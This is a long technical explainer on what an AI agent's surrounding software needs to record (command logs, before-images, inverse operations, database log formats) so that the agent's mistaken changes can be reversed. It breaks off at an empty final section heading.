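# Before-images and command logs: what to record so that an AI agent's changes can be reversed

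## What a command log and a before-image each record

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents edit source code, update databases and operate online services, and some of the changes they make are mistakes. Whether anyone can reverse a mistake depends largely on what the surrounding software recorded. It can record the commands that the agent issued, keep a copy of the data that each command overwrote, or do both. Databases have had to reverse half-finished changes for decades, so this choice is older than agents, and most of the vocabulary comes from databases.

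Agents act through tool calls, which are requests to a program or service. Each call contains the name of an operation and its arguments, the values the operation should work with. Many agents send their calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to outside tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog gives the example of a call to a tool named "search" with one argument, the query "otters". The rest of the request contains details such as the protocol version and the identity of the client program. The request doesn't describe the data as it stood before the call, and no description is needed here because a search doesn't change any data.

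Suppose an agent looks after customer records, and record 7 has status "open" and credit 100. The agent calls set_status(7, "closed"), the service overwrites the status, and a minute later a supervisor notices that this was the wrong customer. The agent had permission to make the call, but Waghmare and Sufi point out in *Can You Undo It?* (2026) that such permission does not establish whether anyone can undo the mistake.

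### Two entries for one call

A command log is a record of the operations issued and their arguments, without the state they changed. Its entry for this call would look something like this:

```
14:02   set_status(7, "closed")
```

A before-image is a copy of the affected data as it stood just before a change (also called the prior state). Its entry would be:

```
14:02   record 7, status: "open"
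```

A supervisor who has only the command log can tell which record and field need repair, but not what the old status was. The entry contains only the new status, which is already visible in the record. "Open" is a fair guess for the old one, but if the service also allows "pending", "suspended" and "disputed", the entry is equally consistent with all of them. It is also consistent with a record that was already "closed" before the command ran.

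The before-image holds the old status of record 7, so the repair only requires writing "open" back. The repair doesn't involve the credit of 100, because the call never changed it.

*CoAgent* (2026), a paper on several agents working in one live system, gives a more severe example of the same loss. Once DROP DATABASE foo has run, nothing can reconstruct the database from that command, because the command destroys the information needed to reverse it.

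In *The Problem*, the opening chapter of their 1987 database textbook, Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman define the before-image of a write as the value the item had immediately before that write. But they want undoing to give the item the value it would have had if the unwanted work had never taken place. The two values are the same as long as nobody else writes to record 7.

An after-image, by contrast, is a copy of the affected data just after a change. For record 7, that is the status "closed". In the slides for their textbook, Elmasri and Navathe (2016) call the before-image the old value of the data item and the after-image the new value.

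Both kinds of record exist in current agent software. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what running programs do. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specify what to store each time an agent executes a tool. The operation name, "execute_tool", is required, while the tool's name, description, type and call identifier are recommended. The arguments and result are recorded only if a developer switches them on, and both carry a warning about sensitive information. The conventions include no field for the state before the call.

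A team that leaves the extras off will therefore see that set_status ran at 14:02, but not the values 7 and "closed". With the extras on, the team has a proper command log. The log could also contain a before-image if set_status happened to return the record as it was before the change, but relying on that would be unwise.

The coding agent OpenDev keeps before-images. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), each entry in its operation log holds the type of operation (create, modify or delete), the file's path, the time, an identifier and the file's content before the operation. When the user asks for an undo, OpenDev reverses the newest entry according to its type. It deletes a file that the agent created, and restores the saved content of a file that the agent modified or deleted. A created file has no earlier content to save, so the type records that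 the file did not exist before. OpenDev also writes the agent's tool calls to a separate transcript of the conversation, which serves as a command log.

### Undo records, inverse operations and snapshots

An undo record is whatever a system stores about one change in order to reverse it. It may be a before-image, as in OpenDev, or an inverse operation, or both.

An inverse operation returns the data exactly to its state before a given operation. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that have to change course midway, puts this as a formula. An action *a* is reversible if there is an action *a*⁻¹ such that

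exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

The formula reads from right to left. Carrying out *a* and then *a*⁻¹ gives the identity, meaning no change. For example, if the agent calls add_credit(7, 20), the credit goes from 100 to 120, and add_credit(7, −20) brings it back to 100. The second call reverses the first whatever the starting credit was.

The call set_status(7, "open") reverses set_status(7, "closed") only if the record was "open" beforehand, as it was in this example. If the record had been "pending", the same call would have left it with a status it never had. No single call reverses set_status(7, "closed") from every starting status, so whoever writes the inverse has to read the old status first. A recorder may store set_status(7, "open") as its undo record, but the "open" in that call is still a before-image, stored as part of a command.

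A compensating action is weaker than an inverse because it offsets an earlier action but may leave traces. The idea was in use by 1981, when Gray's *The Transaction Concept* described how a business that has underpaid a worker runs another transaction to pay the difference. The books then show both payments, and the worker had too little money until the second one.

Undoing a change can leave a small trace. Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create a table in SQLite, a small database engine, and then dropped the table. An empty internal table that SQLite uses to number rows remained.

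A record of the old state is only one of the conditions that Waghmare and Sufi set for exact restoration. Whoever performs the undo must already have the authority to write the old state back without another person intervening, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If closing record 7 sent the customer an email, writing "open" back repairs the record but does not undo the email, and sending an apology would be a compensating action rather than exact restoration.

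A snapshot is a copy of a whole system's state at one moment, while a before-image covers only the data affected by one change. Suppose the customer service makes a snapshot every midnight. The status it holds for record 7 may be out of date. If a colleague moved the record from "pending" to "open" at nine in the morning, the snapshot still holds "pending". Restoring the entire snapshot would also discard everyone else's work since midnight.

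A snapshot covers changes that nobody thought to record individually. OpenDev's operation log misses files that change as a side effect of a shell command, such as when installing a package rewrites a list of dependencies. So OpenDev also stores a copy of the project directory in its own hidden repository at every step that modifies files.

### The same loss in a three-line file

The standard program diff compares two text files and prints the differences, and it can print them in a form that someone can reverse or in a form that nobody can. Put the customer record into a file:

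```
customer: 7
status: open
credit: 100
```

In the new version of the file the second line reads "status: closed". One of diff's output formats is a list of commands for ed, an old text editor. For this change the ed script is:

```
2c
status: closed
.
```

In the syntax described in GNU's *Detailed ed*, "2c" means "change line 2", the next line is the new text, and the lone period ends the input. This script is a command log with one entry. Someone who has the script and the old file can produce the new file.

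Someone who has only the new file and the script can tell that line 2 changed, but not what it contained before. GNU's *ed Scripts* confirms that the format lacks the information needed to apply a difference in reverse.

Diff's normal format describes the same edit like this:

```
2c2
< status: open
---
> status: closed
```

The line marked "<" comes from the old file and the line marked ">" from the new one, so the entry holds both a before-image and an after-image. The command now also has a second number, which gives the position in the new file. GNU's *Detailed Normal* explains how to read such a command in either direction. Read forwards, "2c2" means replacing line 2 of the old file with line 2 of the new file, and read backwards, it means restoring the old line.

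The program patch, which applies such differences to files, applies them in reverse when the user adds the option -R. It swaps the old and new lines of each block of differences before applying it. In this file, it replaces "status: closed" with "status: open". The option does not work on ed scripts because, according to the manual page *patch(1)*, there is "too little information to reconstruct the reverse operation".

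Deletion makes the contrast starker. If the edit had removed the credit line, the whole ed script would have been "3d", with no sign of the 100. The normal format would have kept the line:

```
3d2
< credit: 100
```

An ed script that adds a fourth line, however, records both the line's text and its position, so a person could reverse it by hand by deleting line 4. The format as a whole is irreversible because a script doesn't keep the text that changes and deletions remove.

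### Explaining, repeating and reversing

A log can help someone explain what happened, repeat a change (redo) or reverse it (undo). A record that works well for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

Databases constantly need to redo changes. SAP's *How Databases Log Data Changes* gives the usual case, a power cut. Any recent changes that have reached working memory but not the permanent data area are lost, and the database has to make them again. SAP lists "before images" and "after images" as other names for its undo and redo entries, respectively.

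The Stanford CS145 teaching page *UNDO and REDO* illustrates both operations with a ticket resale. Seat 42 passes from buyer ab12 to buyer zx198. The log stores both buyers, so undo can write ab12 back into the record and redo can write zx198. In ARIES, the recovery method that Mohan, Haderle and colleagues published in 1992, a log record may have an undo part, a redo part or both.

Gray found older precedents. Theseus unrolled a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string was an undo log for his route, but not for his killing of the Minotaur. Hansel and Gretel's trail of crumbs was both an undo and a redo log, because the children could have followed it back home and their parents could have followed it forward to find them. The log was lost when a bird ate the crumbs.

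For the call on record 7, the three records compare as follows.

| Record | Explain | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command log: set_status(7, "closed") | Yes, including the operation the agent chose | Yes, if the operation behaves as it did the first time | No, the old status is missing |
| Before-image: "open" | Only what the status used to be | No | Yes |
| After-image: "closed" | Only what the status became | Yes | No |

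A command log and an after-image both support redo, but running a logged command again can apply the same change twice. Suppose a crash leaves it unclear whether add_credit(7, 20) raised the credit from 100 to 120. Running the command again gives 120 if it had not taken effect, and 140 if it had. Writing the after-image gives 120 in either case.

Commands have the advantage of being easy to chain. GNU's manual shows how to join a series of ed scripts end to end and turn the oldest version of a file into the newest in one go. Someone who still has an old snapshot can even undo a change by replaying every command except the unwanted one.

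A command log is much better than a before-image for explaining a change, because it shows as much of the agent's intent as the call contained. If the status of record 7 changed from "open" to "closed", the agent might have called set_status, or it might have called merge_records(7, 12) to combine two duplicate customers. The images of the status field are identical in both cases, so a supervisor who wants to know what the agent was trying to do, and whether it is likely to do it again, needs the name of the operation. To learn the agent's reasons, the supervisor would have to read the conversation transcript.

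A recorder that stores only differences in state also misses calls that changed nothing, such as an attempt to close a record that is already closed or a call that the service rejects. A command log still records these attempts.

The difference between the two records grows when one call changes a lot of data. Suppose the agent runs close_inactive(90), meant to close every customer record without activity for 90 days, and the service closes 400 of them. The before-images hold the 400 old statuses, which are enough to reopen every record. But only the command log, in one line, shows that the 400 closures came from a single decision and that the mistake may be the number 90.

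## Checking whether an operation's arguments are enough to undo it

A command log is enough to undo add_credit(7, 20) but not set_status(7, "closed"). Someone building a recorder has to decide which case applies to each operation before the agent uses it, because the recorder can't copy the old state after a call has overwritten it.

An operation's arguments are enough to undo it only if calling it with those arguments never turns two different possible prior states into the same later state. If it does, whoever performs the undo has the same data and the same log entry in both cases and can only guess which prior state to restore.

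Suppose record 7 also has a newsletter flag that is either on or off. The call toggle_newsletter(7) switches the flag to the other value. The two prior states lead to different results, so the call passes the test, and a second toggle undoes it. The call set_newsletter(7, "on") fails the test because the flag ends up on whether it started on or off.

Whether an operation's arguments are enough to undo it depends on which prior states are possible. *Revisable by Design* lists setting and unsetting a flag, and creating and deleting a file, as exactly reversible pairs. But unsetting a flag reverses setting it only if the flag was previously unset. Deleting a new file reverses its creation only if no file was already at that path, and some tools that "create" a file replace any existing one. Re-creating a deleted file requires its old contents, but a delete call contains only the path.

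A developer can make an operation's arguments enough to undo it by having the tool reject some calls. For example, a create_file call can be undone from its arguments if the tool fails when the path is taken. The same is true of a version of set_status that takes the expected old status as an extra argument, as in set_status(7, "open", "closed"), and changes the record only if it is currently "open". The log entry then contains the before-image, because the agent had to supply it. The log must also show whether the call succeeded. If record 7 was "pending", the service rejected the call, and an undo would wrongly change the status to "open".

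The result of the test also depends on how much counts as the state. Toggling the flag twice restores the flag, but the record may now have a new "last modified" time. Waghmare and Sufi found a less obvious case in Git, a program that keeps the history of a set of files. In their catalogue of agent tools, they rated a Git commit as exactly restorable because a command called a soft reset moves the history back by one step. But when a merge was pending at the time of the commit, the reset did not restore all of the merge state.

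### How much information is missing

When an operation fails the test, the record needs something extra to tell the colliding prior states apart. The minimum, in bits (values that are either 0 or 1), is

extra bits = ⌈log₂ μ⌉

Here μ is the largest number of prior states that share one later state, and the brackets mean rounding up. *Embedding of Large Boolean Functions for Reversible Logic* (Soeken, Wille and colleagues, 2014), a paper on circuits that can run backwards, gives the formula. Fewer bits are not enough, because *k* bits have only 2ᵏ different values and each of the μ states needs its own. The number of bits in the formula is enough, because the prior states that share a result can be numbered from 0 to μ − 1, and the recorder then stores the number of the one that applied.

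The paper's example is the AND function, which takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. Three of the four possible inputs give 0, so μ is 3. The base-2 logarithm of 3 is about 1.58, which rounds up to 2, so a reversible version of AND has to output two additional bits.

The same count for some tool calls:

| Call | Most prior states that share a result | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|
| Toggle a flag | 1 | 0 |
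| Add a label that may already be present | 2 | 1 |
| Overwrite a status that has eight possible values | 8 | 3 |
| Delete an arbitrary 4 KB record | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 32,768 |

The last figure is the size of the record itself, 4,096 bytes at 8 bits per byte. It is an upper limit, because real records are rarely arbitrary. If the record was a copy of one of 1,000 standard templates, 10 bits would be enough to identify it, as long as somebody still had the templates.

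The bit count is useful as a lower limit on how much information the log must hold, though in practice a developer would store the word "open" rather than a three-bit code for the status. A log that keeps only the time of a deletion and the name of whoever ordered it holds too little information for any recovery program to rebuild an arbitrary 4 KB record.

Soeken and colleagues proved that finding the minimum for an arbitrary function is coNP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the functions grow. A recorder rarely needs the exact figure, because one pair of colliding prior states proves that the arguments are not enough, and a complete before-image is enough whatever the minimum is. A developer can look for collisions by running the same call on copies of the data that start in different states. For set_status(7, "closed"), a run from "open" and a run from "pending" both end at "closed",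 so the arguments are not enough to undo the call. Failing to find a collision proves much less, as price changes show.

### Price changes and rounding

Suppose an agent changes a shop's prices by a percentage and the service rounds each result to the nearest cent, with half a cent going up. A 10% rise passes the test. Two prices that were one cent apart are 1.1 cents apart before rounding, so rounding cannot merge them. For example, $10.05 becomes $11.055 and then $11.06, while $10.06 becomes $11.07. Dividing the new price by 1.1 and rounding again gives the old price. (Taking 10% off does not, since it turns $11.06 into $9.95.)

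A 10% cut fails the test. Prices one cent apart are now only 0.9 cents apart before rounding, and some of them merge:

- $10.05 × 0.9 = $9.045, which rounds to $9.05
- $10.06 × 0.9 = $9.054, which rounds to $9.05

Dividing $9.05 by 0.9 gives $10.06 after rounding, which is wrong if the original price was $10.05. The same error occurs for every price that ends in 5 and for no others. A developer who tested the undo on $10.00 and $19.99 would see it work both times, and the mistake would surface later on an item that used to cost $4.95 and now costs $4.96. At most two old prices produce the same discounted price, so one extra bit per price would be enough to tell them apart, but storing the old price is simpler.

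Limits cause the same problem. Subtracting 20 from a customer's credit reverses adding 20, unless the service caps credit at 500 and the addition hits the cap. Customers who had 485 and 495 would both end up with 500, and subtracting 20 would leave both with 480.

### Reverse computation in simulations

Some simulation software applies this kind of analysis to every statement in a program. In "optimistic" parallel simulations, each processor handles events without waiting for the others, and must roll back its work if it acted on incomplete information. The usual method was to save the old values before each event. In *Efficient Optimistic Parallel Simulations Using Reverse Computation*, Carothers, Perumalla and Fujimoto (1999) proposed running the inverse of each statement in the opposite order, and saving only the information the inverses need but can't recover themselves.

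Constructive assignments, such as adding 5 to a variable, can be undone without any saved history, but destructive ones, such as giving a variable a new value or keeping only the remainder of a division, require it. Overwriting *k* bytes requires saving 8*k* bits, the same as a before-image. An "if" statement takes one bit to record which branch ran, plus the bits for whichever branch requires more. A choice among *n* branches takes log₂ *n* bits instead of one. A loop takes the number of bits its body requires, multiplied by the number of iterations.

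Multiplication and division count as constructive, but they can lose information. Multiplying by zero gives zero from any starting value, and a result may be too large for its variable.

Their main example is a network device that puts arriving packets in a queue with limited room. If there is room, the simulation adds one to the queue length. If not, it adds one to a count of lost packets. Both statements are constructive, yet the event as a whole fails the test. If the queue holds at most 100 packets, and after an arrival it contains 100 and the lost count is 5, there are two possible earlier states. Either the queue had 99 packets and the lost count was already 5, or the queue was full and the lost count was 4. Saving one bit to record which branch ran is enough to tell them apart. For the whole model, two bits replaced several hundred bytes of saved state.

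Many agent tools contain an "if" that the arguments don't reveal. For example, a tool top_up(7) might add 20 to any credit below 50 and 10 to any other. A credit of 60 afterwards could have been 40 or 50 before. Even the developer who wrote both branches may think of the tool as simple addition.

A computation can also be reversible even though its individual steps are not. Exchanging the values of two variables takes several destructive assignments, but a second exchange undoes it without any saved data. Carothers and colleagues used a subtler case, the random number generators used in simulations. These repeatedly multiply a number by a constant and keep the remainder after dividing by a prime. Taking a remainder normally destroys information, since 5, 12 and 19 all leave 5 when divided by 7. But a generator that multiplies by 3, keeps the remainder after dividing by 7, and only ever holds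 a number from 1 to 6 can be reversed by multiplying by 5 and taking the remainder again. For example, it turns 4 into 5, because 4 × 3 is 12, which leaves 5. The reverse step turns that 5 back into 4, because 5 × 5 is 25, which leaves 4. For a multiplier *a* and a prime *m*, the reversing multiplier is *a*ᵐ⁻² mod *m* (here 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 5). So it is worth testing a tool call as a whole before concluding from its code that it needs a before-image.

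On the two sample models, reverse computation ran up to six times as fast as saving state, but that is a weak reason to use it for agents. In one of them, an event took a few microseconds, so copying even 112 bytes was a noticeable part of the work. A tool call to an online service takes far longer, so the time saved by not reading one old status rarely justifies the risk of a faulty inverse.

### What common tool operations need

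Many calls also return a response, which the recorder can store. The arguments and response are then enough to undo the call if no two prior states lead to both the same later state and the same response.

The table sorts common operations by what an undo needs, assuming that the log shows whether each call succeeded.

| Operation | Undo needs | What the arguments leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Toggle a flag, or add to a number with no limit | Arguments alone | Nothing |
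| Move a file, with a tool that refuses to overwrite | Arguments alone | Nothing |
| Create a record whose ID the service chooses | Arguments and response | The new ID |
| Add a label | Arguments and response, if the response states whether the label was new; otherwise prior state | Whether the label was already there |
| Overwrite a field or a file | Prior state | The old contents, or the fact that there were none |
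| Delete a record or a file | Prior state | The full contents |
| Remove an item from an ordered list | Prior state | The item's position, and its contents if the call only names it |
| Move a file onto an existing one | Prior state | The contents of the file that was there |
| Set someone's permission | Prior state | The earlier permission |
| Update every row that meets a condition | Prior state | Which rows matched, and their old values |
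| Delete a record and everything that depends on it | Prior state | All the dependent records |

Creating a record is the standard example of an operation whose response should be stored so that it can be undone. Suppose the agent calls create_customer("Ada Lim"), and the database now has two customers with that name, numbers 12 and 31. Someone who has only the arguments can't tell which one to delete. If the service returned "31" and the recorder kept it, the undo is delete_customer(31).

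Services could return more than an ID. *NaSh* (2025), a paper about a command line that a language model operates, proposes that every call return an "undo context" with the information needed to start an undo and any constraints on it, such as a time limit. A service that relied on other services would combine their constraints, for instance by passing on the earliest deadline. For now, a developer working with existing tools has to find out what each response contains, and a plain "OK" adds nothing that helps with the undo.

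Ordered lists are easy to get wrong because so little information is missing. If an agent removes the spelling check from a list of eight processing steps, the check could have been in any of eight positions. The record needs three more bits to identify the position, and without them an undo may put the step back in the wrong place. *EvoUndo* (2026), which deals with agents that modify the software they run in, saves the exact position along with the item. For files, it saves both the contents and whether the file existed.

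Moving a file preserves its data but can overwrite a file at the destination. After report.txt is moved to final.txt, the disk looks the same whether final.txt was previously absent, empty or the only copy of important work. Moving the file back restores report.txt but leaves final.txt missing. According to Microsoft's manual, the Windows command move prompts before overwriting a file, except when it runs inside a batch script, and an agent may well run its commands from a script.

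The same move command can also do different things in different prior states. According to Microsoft, if someone uses the PowerShell command Move-Item to move several files into a folder called Textfiles that does not exist, the first file becomes a file called Textfiles. The command then reports an error because that file already exists. A tool that overwrote files instead of stopping would replace each file with the next and leave only the last, though the command log would still list the name of every lost file.

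Permission changes are a kind of overwriting. If the agent makes Lee a "viewer" of a budget file, Lee may previously have been an editor, a viewer or nobody at all. Removing Lee's access is the right undo in only one of those cases. An agent can also remove its own right to change permissions, and then even a perfect before-image is useless until somebody else steps in. (Nor does restoring the old permission affect anything that Lee has already read.)

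The rows of such a table should describe calls rather than tools, because one tool can belong in several rows. Waghmare and Sufi rate each tool by its broadest possible effect and lower the rating only when the arguments match a narrow form defined in advance. They warn against treating every database command that starts with SELECT as read-only, since a query can call functions that change data. Options are also easy to miss. In their own review, an AI-proposed rating put a tool called browser_find in the lowest class and did not account for the tool accepting the name of an output file.

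### Why a bulk update needs the list of rows

A bulk update changes every row that meets a condition. This one closes all open customers:

```
UPDATE customers SET status = 'closed' WHERE status = 'open'
```

Unusually, the command contains the old value. Every row it changed was "open", so it might seem that the undo needs nothing else. But consider three customers:

| Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
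| 7 | open | closed |
| 8 | closed | closed |
| 9 | open | closed |

Record 8 was already closed before the operation, so reopening every closed customer would reopen it by mistake. Running the condition again wouldn't find the affected rows either, because no customer is "open" any more. Undoing the operation therefore requires a list of the records it changed, 7 and 9.

Each customer who is closed after the update may have been open or closed before it, so the list needs one bit per closed customer. With 10,000 closed customers, that is 1,250 bytes. Databases often report how many rows an update changed, but this count helps very little. If the database reports "2 rows" for the example, the two changed customers could be 7 and 8, 7 and 9, or 8 and 9.

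Even if an operation is reversible for each row, a condition can make its arguments insufficient to undo it. Suppose the agent adds 20 to every credit below 100. A customer who had 90 now has 110, and so does a customer who had 110 and didn't qualify. Subtracting 20 from every credit of 110 would restore the first customer's credit but wrongly reduce the second's to 90.

Conditions that involve the date can also match different rows over time. The earlier call close_inactive(90), for example, would match a different set of customers a day later, so the recorder has to store the identifiers of the matched rows when the update runs. It also has to store their old values, unless the command determines them, as in the UPDATE above.

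### One update in MariaDB's two log formats

The database MariaDB can keep a "binary log" of changes, which other servers use to maintain copies of the data. In statement format, the log contains the text of each command. In row format, it contains images of the rows that each command changed. MariaDB's undo feature can use row format but not statement format.

MariaDB's *Flashback* describes the undo feature, called flashback, in which a program reads the row images and translates each change into its opposite. An INSERT, which adds a row, becomes a DELETE, and a DELETE becomes an INSERT. For an UPDATE, the program swaps the before-image and the after-image. Someone then runs the translated changes on the database.

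A developer's test makes a good worked example. Song, in *MDEV-32894 mysqlbinlog flashback support binlog_row_image FULL_NODUP mode*, filled a table with four rows and changed all of them with a single UPDATE that had no condition. Two of the five columns it changed are enough to show the effect, with the dates left out of the times:

```
UPDATE t1 SET c03 = 2, c12 = '11:00'
```

| Row | c03 before | c03 after | c12 before | c12 after |
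|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
| 3 | empty | 2 | empty | 11:00 |
| 4 | empty | 2 | empty | 11:00 |

A log in statement format would contain only the command. The condition isn't an obstacle here because the update matched every row, but the command doesn't show that c03 used to be 1 in two rows and empty in the others. The row log contains four pairs of images. After flashback swapped them and wrote the old values back, the test compared a checksum of the table, a number derived from its contents, with the one from before the update, and the two had to match for the test to pass. When the test switches the log to statement format, MariaDB warns that flashback does not support it.

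Row format alone is not sufficient either. MariaDB's instructions call for "full" row images, which include every column. If the log contained only a deleted row's identifier, for example, flashback could reinsert the row with that identifier but not its other values. Song's change also made flashback work with a format that saves some space by recording every column in the before-image but only the changed columns in the after-image.

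Flashback cannot reverse DROP, which removes a table, TRUNCATE, which empties one, or ALTER, which changes its structure. MariaDB logs these as statements even when the rest of the log is in row format, so there are no row images to swap. With full row images, flashback can therefore restore the rows after DELETE FROM customers but not after TRUNCATE customers, even though both commands empty the table and an agent might consider them interchangeable.

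### Deletions that never reach the log

Even full row images can be incomplete when one deletion triggers others. Suppose a shop's database uses the rule ON DELETE CASCADE to delete a customer's orders along with the customer. The call delete_customer(7) names only the customer record. Afterwards, the orders table contains no orders for customer 7, whether there were none before the call or 300.

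A row log can omit orders deleted by a cascade from their customer. *DELETE of rows in child tables are not logged*, an entry in MariaDB's issue tracker, describes cascades in which the binary log records only the deletion of the parent row. Flashback works from that log, so in those cases it would restore the customer without the orders.

The cause is how the database divides its work. According to Oracle, in the related database MySQL before version 9.6, one layer of the server interpreted SQL commands and another, the storage engine InnoDB, carried out the cascades by itself. The SQL layer received no information about the additional deletions, so they did not appear in the row-based log. Newer versions can handle these rules in the SQL layer, but according to MySQL's manual, cascaded changes still produce no separate row entries when InnoDB carries them out.

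For ordinary copying between servers, the gap may be harmless, because the second server can apply the same rule and delete the same orders itself. An undo can't recover the orders this way, because no database has a rule that restores a customer's deleted orders when the customer is reinserted. Anyone who plans to rely on a database's log for undo should delete a test customer who has orders and check that the orders appear in the log.

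## Choosing the form of the undo record: values, operations or a mixture

Suppose the agent calls add_credit(7, 5), and the credit on record 7 goes from 100 to 105. The undo record could hold a value, "the credit was 100", or an operation, "subtract 5 from the credit". If someone undoes the call straight away, either one restores the credit to 100. The results can differ if another program has changed the credit in the meantime, if the data has moved, or if the undo runs twice.

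### One change in three forms

A database stores its records on pages, which are fixed-size blocks that it reads from disk and writes back whole. For example, record 7 might be the third record on page 12.

Physical logging records a change as stored values at a location. *A Survey of B-Tree Logging and Recovery Techniques* (Graefe, 2012) describes entries that consist of a position within the page and exact copies of the bytes there. Some contain the complete page before and after the change. Logical logging records the operation without identifying pages or bytes.

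Physiological logging records an operation within one identified page. The name combines "physical" and "logical". Graefe quotes Gray and Reuter's 1992 definition, "physical to a page, logical within a page".

The change to the credit looks like this in each form:

| Form | Location | To undo | To redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Page 12, bytes 340 to 343 | Write 100 | Write 105 |
| Logical | Customer 7 | Subtract 5 from the credit | Add 5 to the credit |
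| Physiological | Page 12, third record | Subtract 5 from the credit | Add 5 to the credit |

*ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues) allows values and operations in the same log. An entry can hold a field's values before and after the change, or an operation such as "add 5 to field 3 of record 15". An entry that records an addition or subtraction needs no before-image.

An insertion shows the difference in size better. When the agent calls create_customer("Ada Lim"), the database puts the new record on a page, perhaps shifts other records to make room, updates its free-space information, and adds an entry to every index. Franklin explains in *Concurrency Control and Recovery* that physical logging has to cover all of these changes, while logical logging needs only to record that an insertion happened and which values were inserted. Physiological logging needs one entry for the data page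 and one for each index page. Each entry contains the new record or key but omits the shifts and the free-space update, which the database can work out again.

Pure logical logging takes the least space, yet Graefe reported in 2012 that no commercial production database had used it. The difficulty is that a crash can leave some of an insertion's pages on disk and lose the others. Franklin points out that it is then hard to determine during recovery which parts of the insertion took effect. A physiological entry avoids this problem because it concerns a single page.

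Haerder and Reuter (1983), in *Principles of Recovery*, made a rough comparison of the costs, measured mainly in disk reads and writes:

| What the log holds | Cost during normal work | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pages | High | Low |
| The bits that differ between two versions of a page | Medium | Low |
| Only the changed entries | Low | Low |
| Operations on records | Very low | Medium |

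A logical undo record contains more than a command log does. Haerder and Reuter note that undoing a statement requires its inverse, which the database has to generate while logging the original. Their example is System R, an early IBM database, which logged each record's identifier with its old and new values.

### When restoring the old value is wrong

Now suppose that another program adds 3 to the same credit before anyone undoes the agent's call:

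| Step | Credit |
|---|---|
| Start | 100 |
| The agent adds 5 | 105 |
| Another program adds 3 | 108 |
| Undo by restoring the before-image | 100 |
| Undo by subtracting 5 instead | 103 |

Without the agent, the credit would have gone from 100 to 103, so subtracting 5 is correct. Restoring 100 also removes the 3 that the other program added. The before-image is accurate, but writing it back undoes the agent's change and every later one.

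Doing nothing can also go wrong, as Franklin shows with a similar case. Suppose nobody undoes the agent's addition, and someone later undoes the other program's addition by restoring its before-image, 105. If the agent's call was also meant to be undone, the credit should now be 100, but the restored value still includes the agent's 5.

Databases can use before-images safely because they lock data. They group changes into transactions, each of which takes effect completely or not at all. A transaction usually keeps an exclusive lock on everything it has written until it ends, so no other transaction can change that data while an undo is still possible.

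An agent's recorder rarely has this protection, because a supervisor may not notice a mistake until the next day, and a service can't block all changes to a customer's record for that long. Saving before-images as databases do, but without the locks that make this safe, reproduces the error in the table.

The locks can slow databases down too. Mohan and colleagues mention banks, where many transfers add to or subtract from the balance of the same branch. Exclusive locks make these transfers wait for one another, even though the order of the additions doesn't matter. If the log holds operations, several unfinished transactions can change the balance at once, because undoing one reverses only its own amount. A recovery method that always logs before-images and after-images can't support this.

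### When subtracting is right

Subtracting 5 works because it commutes with adding 3, meaning that the two operations give the same result in either order. The general condition is easy to derive. Let *s* be the original state, *a* the agent's operation, *b* the later change by someone else and *u* the undo. Then

*u*(*b*(*a*(*s*))) = *b*(*u*(*a*(*s*))) = *b*(*s*)

The first step swaps *u* and *b*, which is allowed if they commute. The second step holds because *u* reverses *a*. The result, *b*(*s*), is the state the later change would have produced on its own.

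If the later change doesn't commute with the undo, subtracting 5 can give a wrong result:

| Later change to the 105 | Credit now | After subtracting 5 | Correct result without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 | 108 | 103 | 103 |
| Double it | 210 | 205 | 200 |
| Set it to 108 | 108 | 103 | 108 |

Restoring 100 would be wrong in all three cases.

In two of the rows the credit goes from 105 to 108, so the agent's recorder gets the same numbers in both. The undo should change the credit to 103 if the other program added 3, but should keep it at 108 if an accountant checked the books and set it to that amount. No undo record for the agent's call can show which result is right, because that depends on somebody else's operation. Subtraction is safe for a field that every program changes only by adding and subtracting, such as a stock count, but if people also overwrite the field, someone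 has to find out what the later change was.

A limit can break the rule even when every program only adds. Suppose the service caps credit at 500 and record 7 starts at 490. The agent adds 5, giving 495. Another program then adds 8, but the cap limits the credit to 500. Subtracting the agent's 5 leaves 495, but without the agent the credit would have been 498. The agent's addition didn't reach the cap, so checking that call alone would not have revealed the problem.

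Rounding has a similar effect. If a program rounds credits to the nearest ten, with halves going up, adding 5 to 100 gives 105, which is rounded to 110. Subtracting 5 then gives 105, whereas the balance would have stayed at 100 if the 5 had never been added. Overflow, where a number becomes too large for its field, behaves like a cap if the service stores the largest possible value instead.

An undo that reverses an operation must also run exactly once. If it subtracts 5 from 108, the correct result is 103, but running it twice gives 98. Physical undo, which restores a recorded value, is idempotent, meaning repeating it makes no difference.

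ARIES avoids applying an operation twice by numbering its log entries and storing on each page the number of the latest entry applied to it. For example, entry 51 might add 5 to a value on a page. If the page's number is 50 after a crash, the addition is missing, so the recovery program makes it and changes the number to 51. If the number is already 51 or higher, the program skips the entry. ARIES also logs each completed step of an undo, so that it doesn't subtract the same 5 again after another crash. Online services rarely expose a number like this, so a recorder that stores "subtract 5" has to keep track of whether the subtraction has happened.

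### A difference is not always an operation

It might seem that any record of the difference between two versions would cope with later changes. Haerder and Reuter describe a form of physical logging that shows otherwise. Instead of the old and new bits, the log holds their exclusive-or, a string with a 1 wherever the two versions differ and a 0 wherever they agree:

| | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
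| Before | 1100100 | 100 |
| After | 1101001 | 105 |
| Exclusive-or | 0001101 | 13 |

Flipping the marked bits turns 105 into 100, and flipping them again restores 105, so one entry works for both undo and redo. A typical change leaves most of a page the same, so the string is mostly zeros and compresses well.

After the other program has added 3, however, the credit is 108, or 1101100 in binary. Flipping the marked bits then gives 1100001, or 97, which is neither the old value nor the correct one. The result is wrong because bit flips commute with each other but not with addition.

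A recorder that stores differences between versions of a file or an object faces the same danger. A difference may be compact and exactly reversible on the version it came from, but produce nonsense when reversed on a later one. Whether it can still be reversed correctly after a later change depends on the kind of difference, so a developer should test an undo both immediately after the call and after another change.

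### When the data has moved

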